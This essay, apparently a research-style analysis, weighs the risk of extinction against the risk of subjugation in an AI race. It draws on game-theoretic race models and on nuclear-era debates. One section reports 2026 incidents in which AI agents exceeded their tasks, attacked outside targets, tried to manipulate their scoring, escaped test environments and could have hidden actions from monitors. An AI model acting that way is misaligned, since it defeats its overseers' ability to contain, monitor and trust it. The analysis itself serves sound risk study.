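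A party with gamma = 2 should therefore care far more about whether it would keep its freedom than about how generous the winner would be. It can accept an 11% chance of losing if it expects to be 100 times richer and independent afterward, but only a 0.18% chance if it expects the same wealth without elections. This makes the doubts about decisive advantage more important than the argument that generosity would cost the winner little. For a party with log utility, the acceptable chance of losing falls only from 30% to 22%, and the loser's income matters more.

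The survey gives some support for a gamma above 1. Doubling income from half the national average to the average raised people's ratings of a society by half a point out of ten, while raising it from 2 to 2.5 times the average hardly changed them. Under log utility (gamma = 1), the second increase should have been worth about a third as much as the first. But ratings may not track utility exactly, and respondents did not compare incomes of 100 and 1,000 times the average.

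The rows for subjugation probably understate how bad it could be. The worst society in the survey was one where people couldn't vote and were often afraid to walk home at night. Subjugation can include prison camps, torture and the killing of family members, which no survey respondent was asked to value. If such a life lowers utility by more than 1 unit a year, no amount of wealth at gamma = 2 could make it as good as an ordinary free life today, and some people would rank it below death.

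### Why people disagree about losing

People differ more about elections than about money or safety. In all eight countries that Adsera and colleagues studied, respondents were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to choose a society if it offered them extra income equal to the average. Free elections raised that likelihood by 9 points in China and 49 in Argentina. Respondents' country accounted for more than half of the explained variation in how much they valued elections, compared with less than a third for income and safety. Elections were the best predictor of choices in Argentina and the United States, while safety was the best predictor in Singapore.

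Many people would also accept less freedom in return for order. When the World Values Survey asked people in more than sixty countries whether freedom or security matters more, freedom was the more popular answer in only five. Between a third and a half of Latin Americans say they would support a military coup if crime were high. A winner who provided safe streets and rising incomes might therefore meet less opposition than advocates of racing assume, at least outside the Americas.

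Chinese people already live without free national elections, but defeat would also replace their own government with a foreign one. The survey doesn't ask about foreign rule, so the Chinese figures don't show that Chinese people have little to lose. Americans would lose both free elections and their own government, so the American figures may understate the loss as well. Someone who sees foreign rule as a national humiliation could rate it as far worse than a domestic dictatorship with the same laws and incomes.

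Leaders have more to lose than the people they govern. A defeated population may keep its homes and most of its income, but its head of government is likely to lose office and, under a hostile ruler, could be imprisoned or killed. A leader who judges the race by that personal loss will rate subordination as much worse than the average citizen would, and may accept a higher risk of catastrophe to avoid it than citizens would.

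## Whether subjugation is better or worse than extinction

A leader who races to escape a rival's rule usually accepts a higher chance of extinction in return for a lower chance of subjugation. To judge that trade, the leader has to know how much worse one disaster is than the other.

### The exchange rate

Write G for the utility of the good outcome, S for subjugation and X for extinction. For simplicity, G is the same whether it comes from winning or from a share. Suppose racing raises the chance of extinction by Δq and lowers the chance of subjugation by Δp. It then changes expected utility by

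Δp × (G − S) − Δq × (G − X)

so the trade is worth making if

Δp / Δq ≥ (G − X) / (G − S)

The right-hand side is the number of percentage points by which racing must cut the risk of subjugation to justify one extra percentage point of extinction risk. It is 1 if the two outcomes are equally bad and below 1 if subjugation is worse.

In the earlier example, racing carried a 15% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of subjugation, while holding back carried 5% and 40%. Racing lowers the chance of subjugation by 20 points and raises the chance of extinction by 10, so the party should race only if its exchange rate is 2 or less.

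The table gives the exchange rate for several valuations of a year of subjugation, on a scale where death is 0 and a free life at today's consumption is 6. A score of 5 is roughly how Adsera and colleagues' respondents valued a life at today's income without elections and with constant fear. In the last two columns, the good outcome is 1,000 times present consumption.

| Utility of a year of subjugation | Good outcome is life today | Thousandfold wealth, gamma = 2 | Thousandfold wealth, log utility |
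|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 0 (no better than death) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| −6 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The exchange rate approaches 1 as the good outcome becomes more valuable, because subjugation and extinction then both lose nearly all the value at stake. A party with log utility that hopes to become a thousand times richer should make the two-for-one trade in every row, while one that hopes only to keep its present life should refuse it in the top row.

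These figures assume that the tyranny lasts as long as humanity otherwise would. If it ends after a tenth of that time, people are then as well off as they would have been, and later years count as much as earlier ones, the loss from subjugation is a tenth as large and every exchange rate is ten times higher. Even if a year of subjugation scores −6, the exchange rate then rises from 0.5 to 5, so the party should refuse the two-for-one trade.

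### Compton and the burning atmosphere

The best-known statement of a preference between subjugation and extinction comes from an earlier arms race. Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer* recounts that in 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, who was responsible for building the American atomic bomb, that the explosion might be hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole planet. But if the Americans stopped, Germany might get the bomb first.

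Compton later said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) quotes the remark from Compton's 1956 memoir, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says he made it to the novelist Pearl Buck. Either way, he said it more than a decade later, when he knew that the air had not caught fire. In the memoir, he also wrote that nobody should have made the bombs without a firm assurance that they could not ignite the air or the sea.

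Polborn takes the remark to mean refusing any trade. In his model of competing developers, a catastrophe is worth −1 to each player, losing but surviving is worth 0, and winning is worth π. A player with π = 0 would accept no extra risk of extinction to win. The exchange rate in this notation is 1 + 1/π, which is infinite when π is zero.

Compton did eventually accept a trade. According to Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, which Polborn quotes, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. If that was the most he would accept to cut the chance of a Nazi victory by one percentage point, his exchange rate was about 3,300 Nazi victories per extinction. This is less extreme than it looks. If a year of Nazi rule scores −6, the rate is 0.5 when the tyranny lasts as long as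 humanity, and it reaches 3,300 when humanity's future is about 6,700 times as long as the tyranny. For a century of Nazi rule, that is a future of about 670,000 years, less than a typical mammal species survives.

The figure itself deserves little trust. The physicist Hans Bethe maintained that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, not merely improbable. Polborn calls the precise bound "pure fantasy" for a different reason. In any single model of the explosion, the air either ignites or doesn't, so the real risk is the chance of having chosen the wrong model. Bomb designers did sometimes choose the wrong one. One early hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the energy they had calculated, because they had neglected the neutrons that one of its lithium isotopes would produce. Polborn suggests that a realistic estimate of the risk might have been 1%. At an exchange rate of 3,300, no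 cut in the chance of a Nazi victory could have justified that risk, while at a rate of 6, the bomb would have had to cut that chance by six percentage points.

The bomb project probably reduced the risk of Nazi rule by less than that. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that the same fear of a runaway reaction contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. Germany had already surrendered by the first test, in July 1945, so whatever risk the scientists took in running it was no longer to avoid Nazi slavery.

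### "Red or dead"

Cold War slogans expressed this choice as "better red than dead" or "better dead than red". The philosopher Bertrand Russell took both sides within about fifteen years. According to *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984), he wrote in October 1945 that he preferred "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to universal domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. Until 1948 he wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. By the early 1960s, according to Time's *Billets-Doux from Bertie*, he would rather have let the Communists take over Britain than risk the annihilation of the human race.

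Russell's preferences may have changed less than this suggests. The United States had two atomic bombs in 1945 and no more than fifty in 1948. Lackey thinks a war at that point would have massacred Russian civilians and ended with the Red Army occupying continental Western Europe. That would have been terrible, but it would not have ended mankind. Once both sides had hydrogen bombs, Russell believed a war could kill everyone. Someone can consistently prefer a limited war to subjugation, and subjugation to extinction.

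In 1958 Russell argued about this with the American philosopher Sidney Hook in the magazine *The New Leader*. According to *Trafalgar Square*, a chapter of Russell's autobiography, Hook thought Russian domination so dreadful that it would be better for the human race to cease to exist. Russell replied that nobody knows the future, which may be far better than the past as long as people survive. His example was the Mongol empire, which was horrible under Genghis Khan and admirable soon afterwards under Kublai Khan. He admitted that Hook could have found examples pointing the other way and that neither of them could prove his case, but he chose the side that left room for hope.

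Someone may think extinction much worse than Soviet rule and still accept a small chance of extinction to avoid a large chance of Soviet rule, so defending nuclear deterrence doesn't require the view Russell attributed to Hook. *Quick and the Dead* (1958), an editorial in the magazine Worldview, also denied that the West faced a simple choice between war and surrender, and trusted imaginative diplomacy more than arms.

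The critics of nuclear deterrence had the better argument on whether subjugation is worse than extinction. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, first published in the 1980s, Kenny (2021) allows that some people might sincerely prefer dying in a nuclear attack to living under Russian control. But the people of Warsaw were already living under it, and Kenny asks whether anyone believes that, in the worst days of martial law, they wanted the West to end their agony with a nuclear bomb.

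McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, adds an argument from liberty. Under Soviet domination, people who would rather die than submit could still choose death, whereas a nuclear war would take the choice away from everyone who would rather live. The argument works for most historical tyrannies, but it is weaker for subjugation as defined here, which allows no exit, since a ruler with total surveillance might also prevent suicide.

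McMahan also answers the claim that people who would risk their own lives for their country should be willing to risk nuclear destruction for it. A soldier may accept death only because other people will live on, so even if everyone would risk their own life, it doesn't follow that they would risk all lives at once.

### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka accepted that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination and still defended deterrence. He thought that a superpower could rank the two disasters and their probabilities but had no reliable numbers for either, so it couldn't calculate expected utility. It could follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but that rule ignores probabilities. Kavka instead proposed the disaster avoidance principle, under which it is rational in this kind of uncertainty to choose the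 option with the lowest total chance of disaster. In his view, war under deterrence was less likely than domination under unilateral disarmament, so the principle favoured deterrence.

Minimising the total chance of disaster means using an exchange rate of 1 between nuclear war and domination. Cutting the risk of domination by one percentage point then justifies raising the risk of war by nearly one point, even though Kavka regarded war as the greater evil. He defended this as a rule for people who don't know the true rate, but they do know that it is above 1. If it is 6, following the rule can mean accepting several times more added risk of war than the reduced risk of domination justifies.

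McMahan found a second problem, which is that Kavka compares only the chance of war under deterrence with the chance of domination under disarmament, although each policy carries some chance of both disasters. Suppose deterrence carries a 10% chance of war and a 6% chance of domination, and disarmament carries 1% and 12%. War under deterrence is less likely than domination under disarmament, as Kavka assumed, but the total chance of disaster is 16% under deterrence and only 13% under disarmament. A party that knows only the rankings can't calculate these totals, so it may be unable to apply the principle.

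McMahan proposed a different test. A policy is better if it lowers the chance of the much worse disaster without raising the chance of the lesser one by significantly more, as long as its other effects don't outweigh the benefit. He gives no number for "significantly", so his test implies an exchange rate somewhat above 1 but no exact figure. He concedes that if disarmament made domination almost certain, deterrence might be the rational choice. Conversely, Kavka concedes that if deterrence were likely to end in war, avoiding disaster would become a "forlorn hope", and limiting its size would matter more.

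In *Immoral Risks*, the philosopher Douglas Lackey (1985) restates his earlier estimate that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Deterrence would then save lives only if it made war more than fifteen times less likely, and he didn't believe that it did. His ratio compares only death tolls and leaves out the freedom that a disarmed country might lose without being attacked, so it can't be used to weigh subjugation against extinction in a race whose losers may survive.

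The comparison also depends on how the harms are spread over time. Rendall (2022) argues that analysts of nuclear deterrence are wrong to focus on its low short-run risk, because deterrence cannot last indefinitely. A 1% annual chance of war becomes a 63% chance over a century. In an AI race, more of the danger may come at once, when the winner deploys systems it can't control. The harm from a rival's rule would also grow with every year it lasted.

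Lackey notes that the five states practising deterrence in 1985 had 33% of the world's population, so two-thirds of the people they put at risk lived elsewhere. McMahan thinks that for many of these people, life under Soviet domination might have been no worse than the life they already had. An AI race would also put bystanders at risk. A small country that would depend on whichever superpower won gains little from one side winning rather than the other, but its people would die in an extinction. For them, almost no reduction in one superpower's risk of subjugation would justify a higher risk of extinction.

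### Conditions people rate as worse than death

A rate below 1 requires a life that is worse than death, and health researchers have found that people judge some conditions to be that bad. The researchers use a scale on which full health is 1 and death is 0. In the time trade-off method, they ask people how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in some condition. If the answer is seven, the condition scores 0.7. For a condition that seems worse than death, they ask how many years of full health would have to follow some time in it for the whole period to be as good as dying now. If five years in the condition need five healthy years to make up for them, it scores −1.

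In British values from the 1990s for the EQ-5D, a widely used health questionnaire, about a third of the 243 health states score below zero. The worst state, which combines confinement to bed, extreme pain and extreme anxiety with an inability to wash, dress or do any usual activity, scores about −0.59. In later English values for a revised version, only about 5% of states score below zero, and the worst scores about −0.29.

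On the scale where today's free life is 6, those two scores become about −3.6 and −1.7. If everyone under subjugation lived permanently in the worst health state, a party should accept one point of extinction risk to avoid 0.63 or 0.78 points of subjugation risk, respectively. Even a brutal regime is unlikely to treat everyone this way. If the rest of the population lived at 5, the average life would be worse than death only if more than 58% of people were permanently in the worst state on the older values, or 75% on the later ones.

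But researchers partly choose where the lower end of the scale lies. If a person wants nine and three-quarter healthy years to make up for three months in a condition, that condition scores −39. The British analysts compressed such answers so that no score fell below −1. Without that step, a party that accepted the −39 would judge the average life worse than death if about 2% of the population lived in that condition. The answer therefore depends on where the scale ends, as it does with the cut-offs for zero consumption.

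The health figures apply best to torture, which also involves extreme pain and fear. They are of little use for judging a regime that only takes away votes and privacy. They also come mostly from healthy people imagining an illness, and people who have a serious condition usually rate life with it higher than healthy people do. If the same is true of oppression, free people overestimate how bad subjugation would be. Each respondent was also deciding about ten years of their own life, not about everyone's life and all later generations.

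### Whether a tyranny ends

Much of today's disagreement about the ranking concerns how long subjugation would last. Russell's bet on the future proved right in Eastern Europe. Poland held partly free elections in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Choosing extinction over Soviet rule would have meant dying out to avoid something that lasted about seventy years in Russia and forty-five in Poland. People who expect any human regime to soften or fall, as these did, should have a very high exchange rate, counting extinction as many times worse than subjugation.

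McMahan's case for future generations also relies on this. He argues, following Derek Parfit, that Soviet domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so that after a few generations everyone alive would owe their existence to it. If their lives were worth living, they could not complain that domination had made them worse off. McMahan concludes that it matters far more that future people exist than that they live free of Soviet rule, "especially since Soviet domination could not be expected to last forever".

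A ruler with decisive AI dominance, who no longer depends on anyone's obedience, might hold power much longer than past rulers. Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which is common among researchers on existential risk, includes both extinction and a dystopia from which humanity can never recover. If most of the value at stake lies in what humanity could still become, both outcomes destroy it and the exchange rate between them is close to 1, whatever daily life is like under the regime.

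Others go further and hold that a lasting tyranny could be worse than extinction. McMahan's own premises allow this. He reasons that if creating a miserable person harms them, then creating a happy person must benefit them, which is why he thinks extinction is so bad. But the same reasoning implies that an endless succession of miserable generations would be worse than none. His premises therefore make extinction worse than tyranny only if life under the tyranny is worth living on average.

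Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, argued in 2025 that a takeover by humans might be worse than a takeover by AI. Developers train AI systems to be honest and considerate and can monitor them closely, while evolution often rewarded cruelty in humans, and a person who seizes absolute power is likely to be more ruthless than most. His main reason for doubt is that an AI that has taken over has already shown that its training failed. The argument compares two kinds of ruler, so it only partly helps rank subjugation against extinction. It matters mostly for takeovers that people survive, because an AI that kills everyone leaves nobody to benefit from its better character.

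Davidson's concern also weakens the case for racing, because a victory could end in tyranny at home. In the earlier example, racing left a 65% chance of a good outcome. If one in ten of those victories ended in domestic tyranny, and holding back carried no such danger, racing would reduce the citizens' total risk of subjugation by 13.5 points instead of 20. They would avoid only 1.35 points of subjugation risk for each extra point of extinction risk, which is a bad trade unless their exchange rate is close to 1 or lower.

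Most governments would probably still prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI, if only because conquest would leave most of their people alive. But nuclear-armed states don't treat survival as an absolute priority, since they keep weapons that add some risk of general war to make conquest less likely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a way to reduce both dangers, using AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that makes verifiable claims about how the chip has been and will be used. States could use such chips to check that a rival follows safety rules, and to back up promises to respect each other's sovereignty. If that worked, a party could lower its risk of subjugation without raising the risk of extinction. States that suspect each other of hiding back doors would have to trust the design, and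 Aarne and Petrie expect that some would accept only a chip designed jointly from the beginning.

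## How much racing adds to the risk of an AI catastrophe

Weighing subjugation against extinction requires an estimate of the added risk from racing, which is the chance of a catastrophe if a party races minus the chance if it holds back. This added risk can be much smaller than the total chance of a catastrophe, because a rival that keeps racing may cause one anyway.

Suppose a party that races has a 15% chance of dying in an extinction and otherwise wins the thousandfold prize. Racing adds 15 percentage points of risk if holding back would remove the danger completely, but only 3 if the rival would still cause an extinction with a probability of 12%. A party with log utility that could otherwise rely on half the prize should accept at most 4.8 added points, so it should hold back in the first case and race in the second. At gamma = 2 the limit is about 0.01 points, and the party should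 hold back in both cases.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how competition creates this risk. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

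A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the inverse of the exchange rate between subjugation and extinction, so an exchange rate of 2 corresponds to an enmity of 0.5.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. At µ = 1, this lets the least able team catch up with the most able one, but at µ = 2 it closes only half the gap.

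Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level s. Suppose there are n teams, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. Each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also wins 1/n of the time with an AI that is ε more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so the risk of a disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

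If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams take more precautions than weaker ones. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the disaster risk calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
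|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is always safer when there is less enmity or when skill matters more. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but not when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner of a larger field is then more likely to be an able team that can take precautions and still win. For example, at µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Complete ignorance of capabilities is the safest condition throughout, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising.

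These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that a team with full precautions never does, and nobody knows whether either is true of advanced AI. In the model, a team without rivals would choose full safety, so all of the risk comes from competition because of how the model is set up.

In the model, the worse the teams consider defeat, the higher the risk of disaster. In the running example, if the loser stays at today's consumption, enmity is 0.54 under log utility and 0.14 at gamma = 2. With two teams, µ = 1 and full information, the disaster risk is then 44% if both teams have log utility and 14% if both have gamma = 2. It is 67% if both consider subordination as bad as extinction.

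### How decisive the race is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, leave room for luck in a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the chance that state 1 wins is

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where m is decisiveness, the degree to which a lead guarantees victory. Suppose a state cuts its safety level by 0.5 while an equally able rival stays careful. At m = 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62%. At m = 6, it rises to 95%, which makes cutting corners much more tempting.

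If two states are equally able and know it, the equations imply a safety level of 2/(m × e), capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.9, the disaster risk is zero at m = 2, 26% at m = 3, 63% at m = 6 and 89% at m = 20. The doubts about whether a lead in AI would be decisive therefore lower the expected harm from racing, because they make defeat less terrible and give states less reason to skimp on safety.

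Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. States ease off when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut precautions drastically when they discover they are close. In the example they plot, openness makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists kept publishing their fission results. By 1942, the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more to get one sooner. The history fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised enmity and spending regardless of what the physicists had learned.

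In an extension of the model that is important for AI, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, so it takes fewer. When winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know their own capability choose a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions count.

### Laggards who gamble

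In these models, each side chooses its precautions once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version of a technology that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

A laggard that hates its rival and has a fair chance of winning with inferior technology will gamble by deploying early. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and the risk falls. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to win by skimping on safety, waits to gamble until it has caught up. In that case, a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

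Slowing a rival down, for example by denying it advanced chips, lowers the risk if the rival falls so far behind that it gives up, but may raise the risk if the rival is left just capable enough to gamble. By contrast, Stafford and colleagues find that enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

Safety research can also backfire through risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when each one becomes less dangerous. Suppose a government can deploy a powerful system with a 30% chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% chance, and it chooses the weaker one. If researchers cut the powerful system's risk to 15%, the government may switch to it, which would triple the chance of disaster. If they cut it to 3%, switching would be safer than staying with the weaker system. In a very hostile race, the government would have deployed the powerful system anyway, so even the cut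 to 15% makes disaster less likely.

### What expert estimates leave out

None of these models can give a probability for the real world, and expert estimates are mostly of the total risk. These include Roussel and colleagues' figure of 15% and the medians of 5% and 10% in the survey Jones cites. The survey's questions were about advanced AI in general, not about how much lower the risk would be without a race. Its respondents also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

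An estimate of the total risk still puts an upper limit on how much racing adds. If the total is 5%, a party with log utility should prefer racing to a reliable half of the prize even if racing causes all of the risk. For racing to be the better choice when the total is 15%, it must cause less than about a third of the risk, and when the total is 50%, less than 6%. At gamma = 2, it must cause less than 0.3% of the risk even when the total is 5%. So a party with log utility needs a fairly good estimate of the added risk, while one with gamma = 2 hardly needs one if the half is reliable.

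Growiec and Prettner collected risk estimates of up to almost 100%. People with estimates that high probably think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. For them, racing is dangerous mainly because it leaves less time to find out how.

### The developers' record in 2026

The best direct evidence about speed and safety comes from the AI companies. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises the account of Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. He says the agents went beyond their assigned tasks, attacked unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system that was scoring them. He adds that they did little tangible damage and that similar but less severe incidents have occurred elsewhere.

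In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September, another of its models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

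During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws through which they could escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI found and repaired these flaws within 11 days of stopping, which suggests that it could have found them earlier if it had stopped earlier. The company also said that it found no route agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is less reassuring given that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified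 the fixes.

However, companies did stop without any law requiring it. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace and wrote that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks more acute. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slowing down, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. The same day, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, which also credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

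The companies have given up little time, though. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during its delay. It had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing 11 days before the announcement, so its delay is weak evidence of what a company short of money would do.

Amodei wants a law that would bar companies from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days, which Häggström (2026) calls hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic describes it as a small first experiment, so caution about an untested rule may explain part of the gap. Still, Anthropic waits less than a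 quarter as long on its own as it would accept if everyone had to wait, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts.

None of this evidence measures how much risk racing adds, because nobody can observe the same companies without competitors, and an unhurried developer would also have made configuration errors. The incidents do show that developers deployed agents inside their own companies before they could reliably contain them. Any estimate of how far a more capable system could exploit similar gaps is a guess.

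### Whether one party's restraint lowers the risk

A common objection to restraint is that rivals will race anyway. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that depends on whether the rival notices the restraint. With two teams, µ = 1, an enmity of 1 and nobody aware of any capability, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the disaster risk is 50%. If one team takes full precautions and the other doesn't change, the careful team usually loses and the risk falls only to 44%. If the other team can see and trust the commitment, it has less need to sacrifice safety, so it raises its own safety level to 0.82 and the risk falls to 12%.

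With five teams, one team's restraint reduces the risk far less because the other four still have each other to fear. Even after they adjust, the risk falls only from 80% to about 75%. So a single party's racing adds the most risk when there are two main rivals who can check on each other. This doesn't establish whether a shared danger gives either of them enough reason to stop.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends staying in the race by arguing that a careful developer can make it safer. He says the danger depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He also argues that leaving the field could hand it to authoritarian powers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone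 does their job.

Suppose a rival working alone has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful developer, whose own system carries a 4% risk, has an even chance of beating it. If the rival doesn't react, the careful developer's entry lowers the total risk to 7%. But if the competition makes the rival hurry, and its risk rises above 16%, the entry raises the total risk above 10%. The result depends as much on how the rival responds as on the careful developer's own standards. In the two-team example above, the rival would take every precaution if it were alone, so the risk starts at zero, and even a perfectly careful newcomer raises it to 12%.

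The last objection is that delay may itself be dangerous. If chip factories keep running while developers pause, computing power accumulates (a "hardware overhang"), and the first company to resume can make a sudden leap instead of small steps. Sudden leaps are harder to handle because developers have fewer chances to learn from the failures of slightly weaker systems.

The longer a pause lasts, the more overhang it creates. If the computing power available for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it rises 17% during a six-week delay and 16-fold during a two-year delay. The pauses of 2026 were therefore too short to create much overhang. A long halt could create a lot, unless it also covered chip production or the developers resumed in stages. Amodei would rather block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety improvements than cap computing power, and under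 such a rule chips could keep accumulating while a model was blocked. The added risk would then depend on whether researchers learned more about controlling the next system during the wait than the larger leap added to what they needed to know.

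## Whether a catastrophe shared by winner and loser deters racing

Many people credit the prospect of mutual destruction with keeping the peace between the nuclear superpowers. A misaligned superintelligence would also destroy both sides, but that danger may deter an AI race less, because holding back offers less protection. A superpower that didn't launch its missiles could expect to survive, whereas a party that stays out of an AI race may still die in a catastrophe that its rival causes. Economists and game theorists who have modelled the problem reach opposite conclusions about whether the shared danger deters racing, mostly because they make different assumptions about what happens to a party that holds back.

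### Tan's cancellation effect

Tan considers two rivals who could each be the first to deploy a very powerful AI. Write V for the value of the prize, I for the cost of deploying, r for the chance that the system is misaligned, D for what a catastrophe would cost each side, and S for the share of the prize that goes to the follower, the side that did not deploy. The expected payoffs are

Leader = (1 − S)(1 − r)V − rD − I

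Follower = S(1 − r)V − rD

Both rivals are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about the average payoff. Each of them deploys as soon as leading pays more than following. Both payoffs contain the term rD, so it drops out of the comparison, and the race ends when V passes

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − r))

The cost of the catastrophe doesn't appear in this threshold, a result that Tan calls the cancellation effect. Deploying is worth more than zero, the payoff if nobody ever deployed, only when V passes a second threshold that does contain D:

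V_S = (I + rD) / ((1 − S)(1 − r))

In Tan's "suicide region", between the two thresholds, a party deploys although it expects a loss from doing so. Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deploying costs 10, the risk is 15% and each side loses 100 in a catastrophe. The thresholds V_P and V_S are then 11.8 and 29.4. If the prize is worth 20, the leader can expect 17 − 15 − 10 = −8 and the follower −15. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather have −8 than −15. If each side loses 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the payoffs become −143 and −150, so the advantage of going first is still 7.

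There is a mistake in Tan's condition for the suicide region. The region exists whenever V_P is below V_S, and the two formulas then give

D > S × I / ((1 − 2S) × r)

Tan's printed condition for a suicide region, D > ((1 − 2S)(1 − r)V − I) / r, must be wrong because it includes V, and neither threshold depends on V. The correct condition is easier to meet. With the figures above, a follower's share of 10% and a prize of 100, it requires a catastrophe that costs at least 8.3, while the printed one requires at least 387. If the winner takes everything, any catastrophe creates a suicide region.

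Tan also finds, correctly, that the region widens as D grows. It widens because deploying at a given point becomes worse for a party, not because anyone deploys sooner. V_P stays at 11.8 whatever D is, so a party deploys at the same point as before.

### When holding back changes the risk

The ruin terms cancel only because Tan gives the leader and the follower the same risk, r. He justifies this by saying that a player who waits has no effect on the likelihood of a catastrophe. If waiting does change the likelihood, we need a second number, r′, for the risk that remains when the party holds back. With S = 0, the party should deploy only if

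(1 − r)V − I > (r − r′)D

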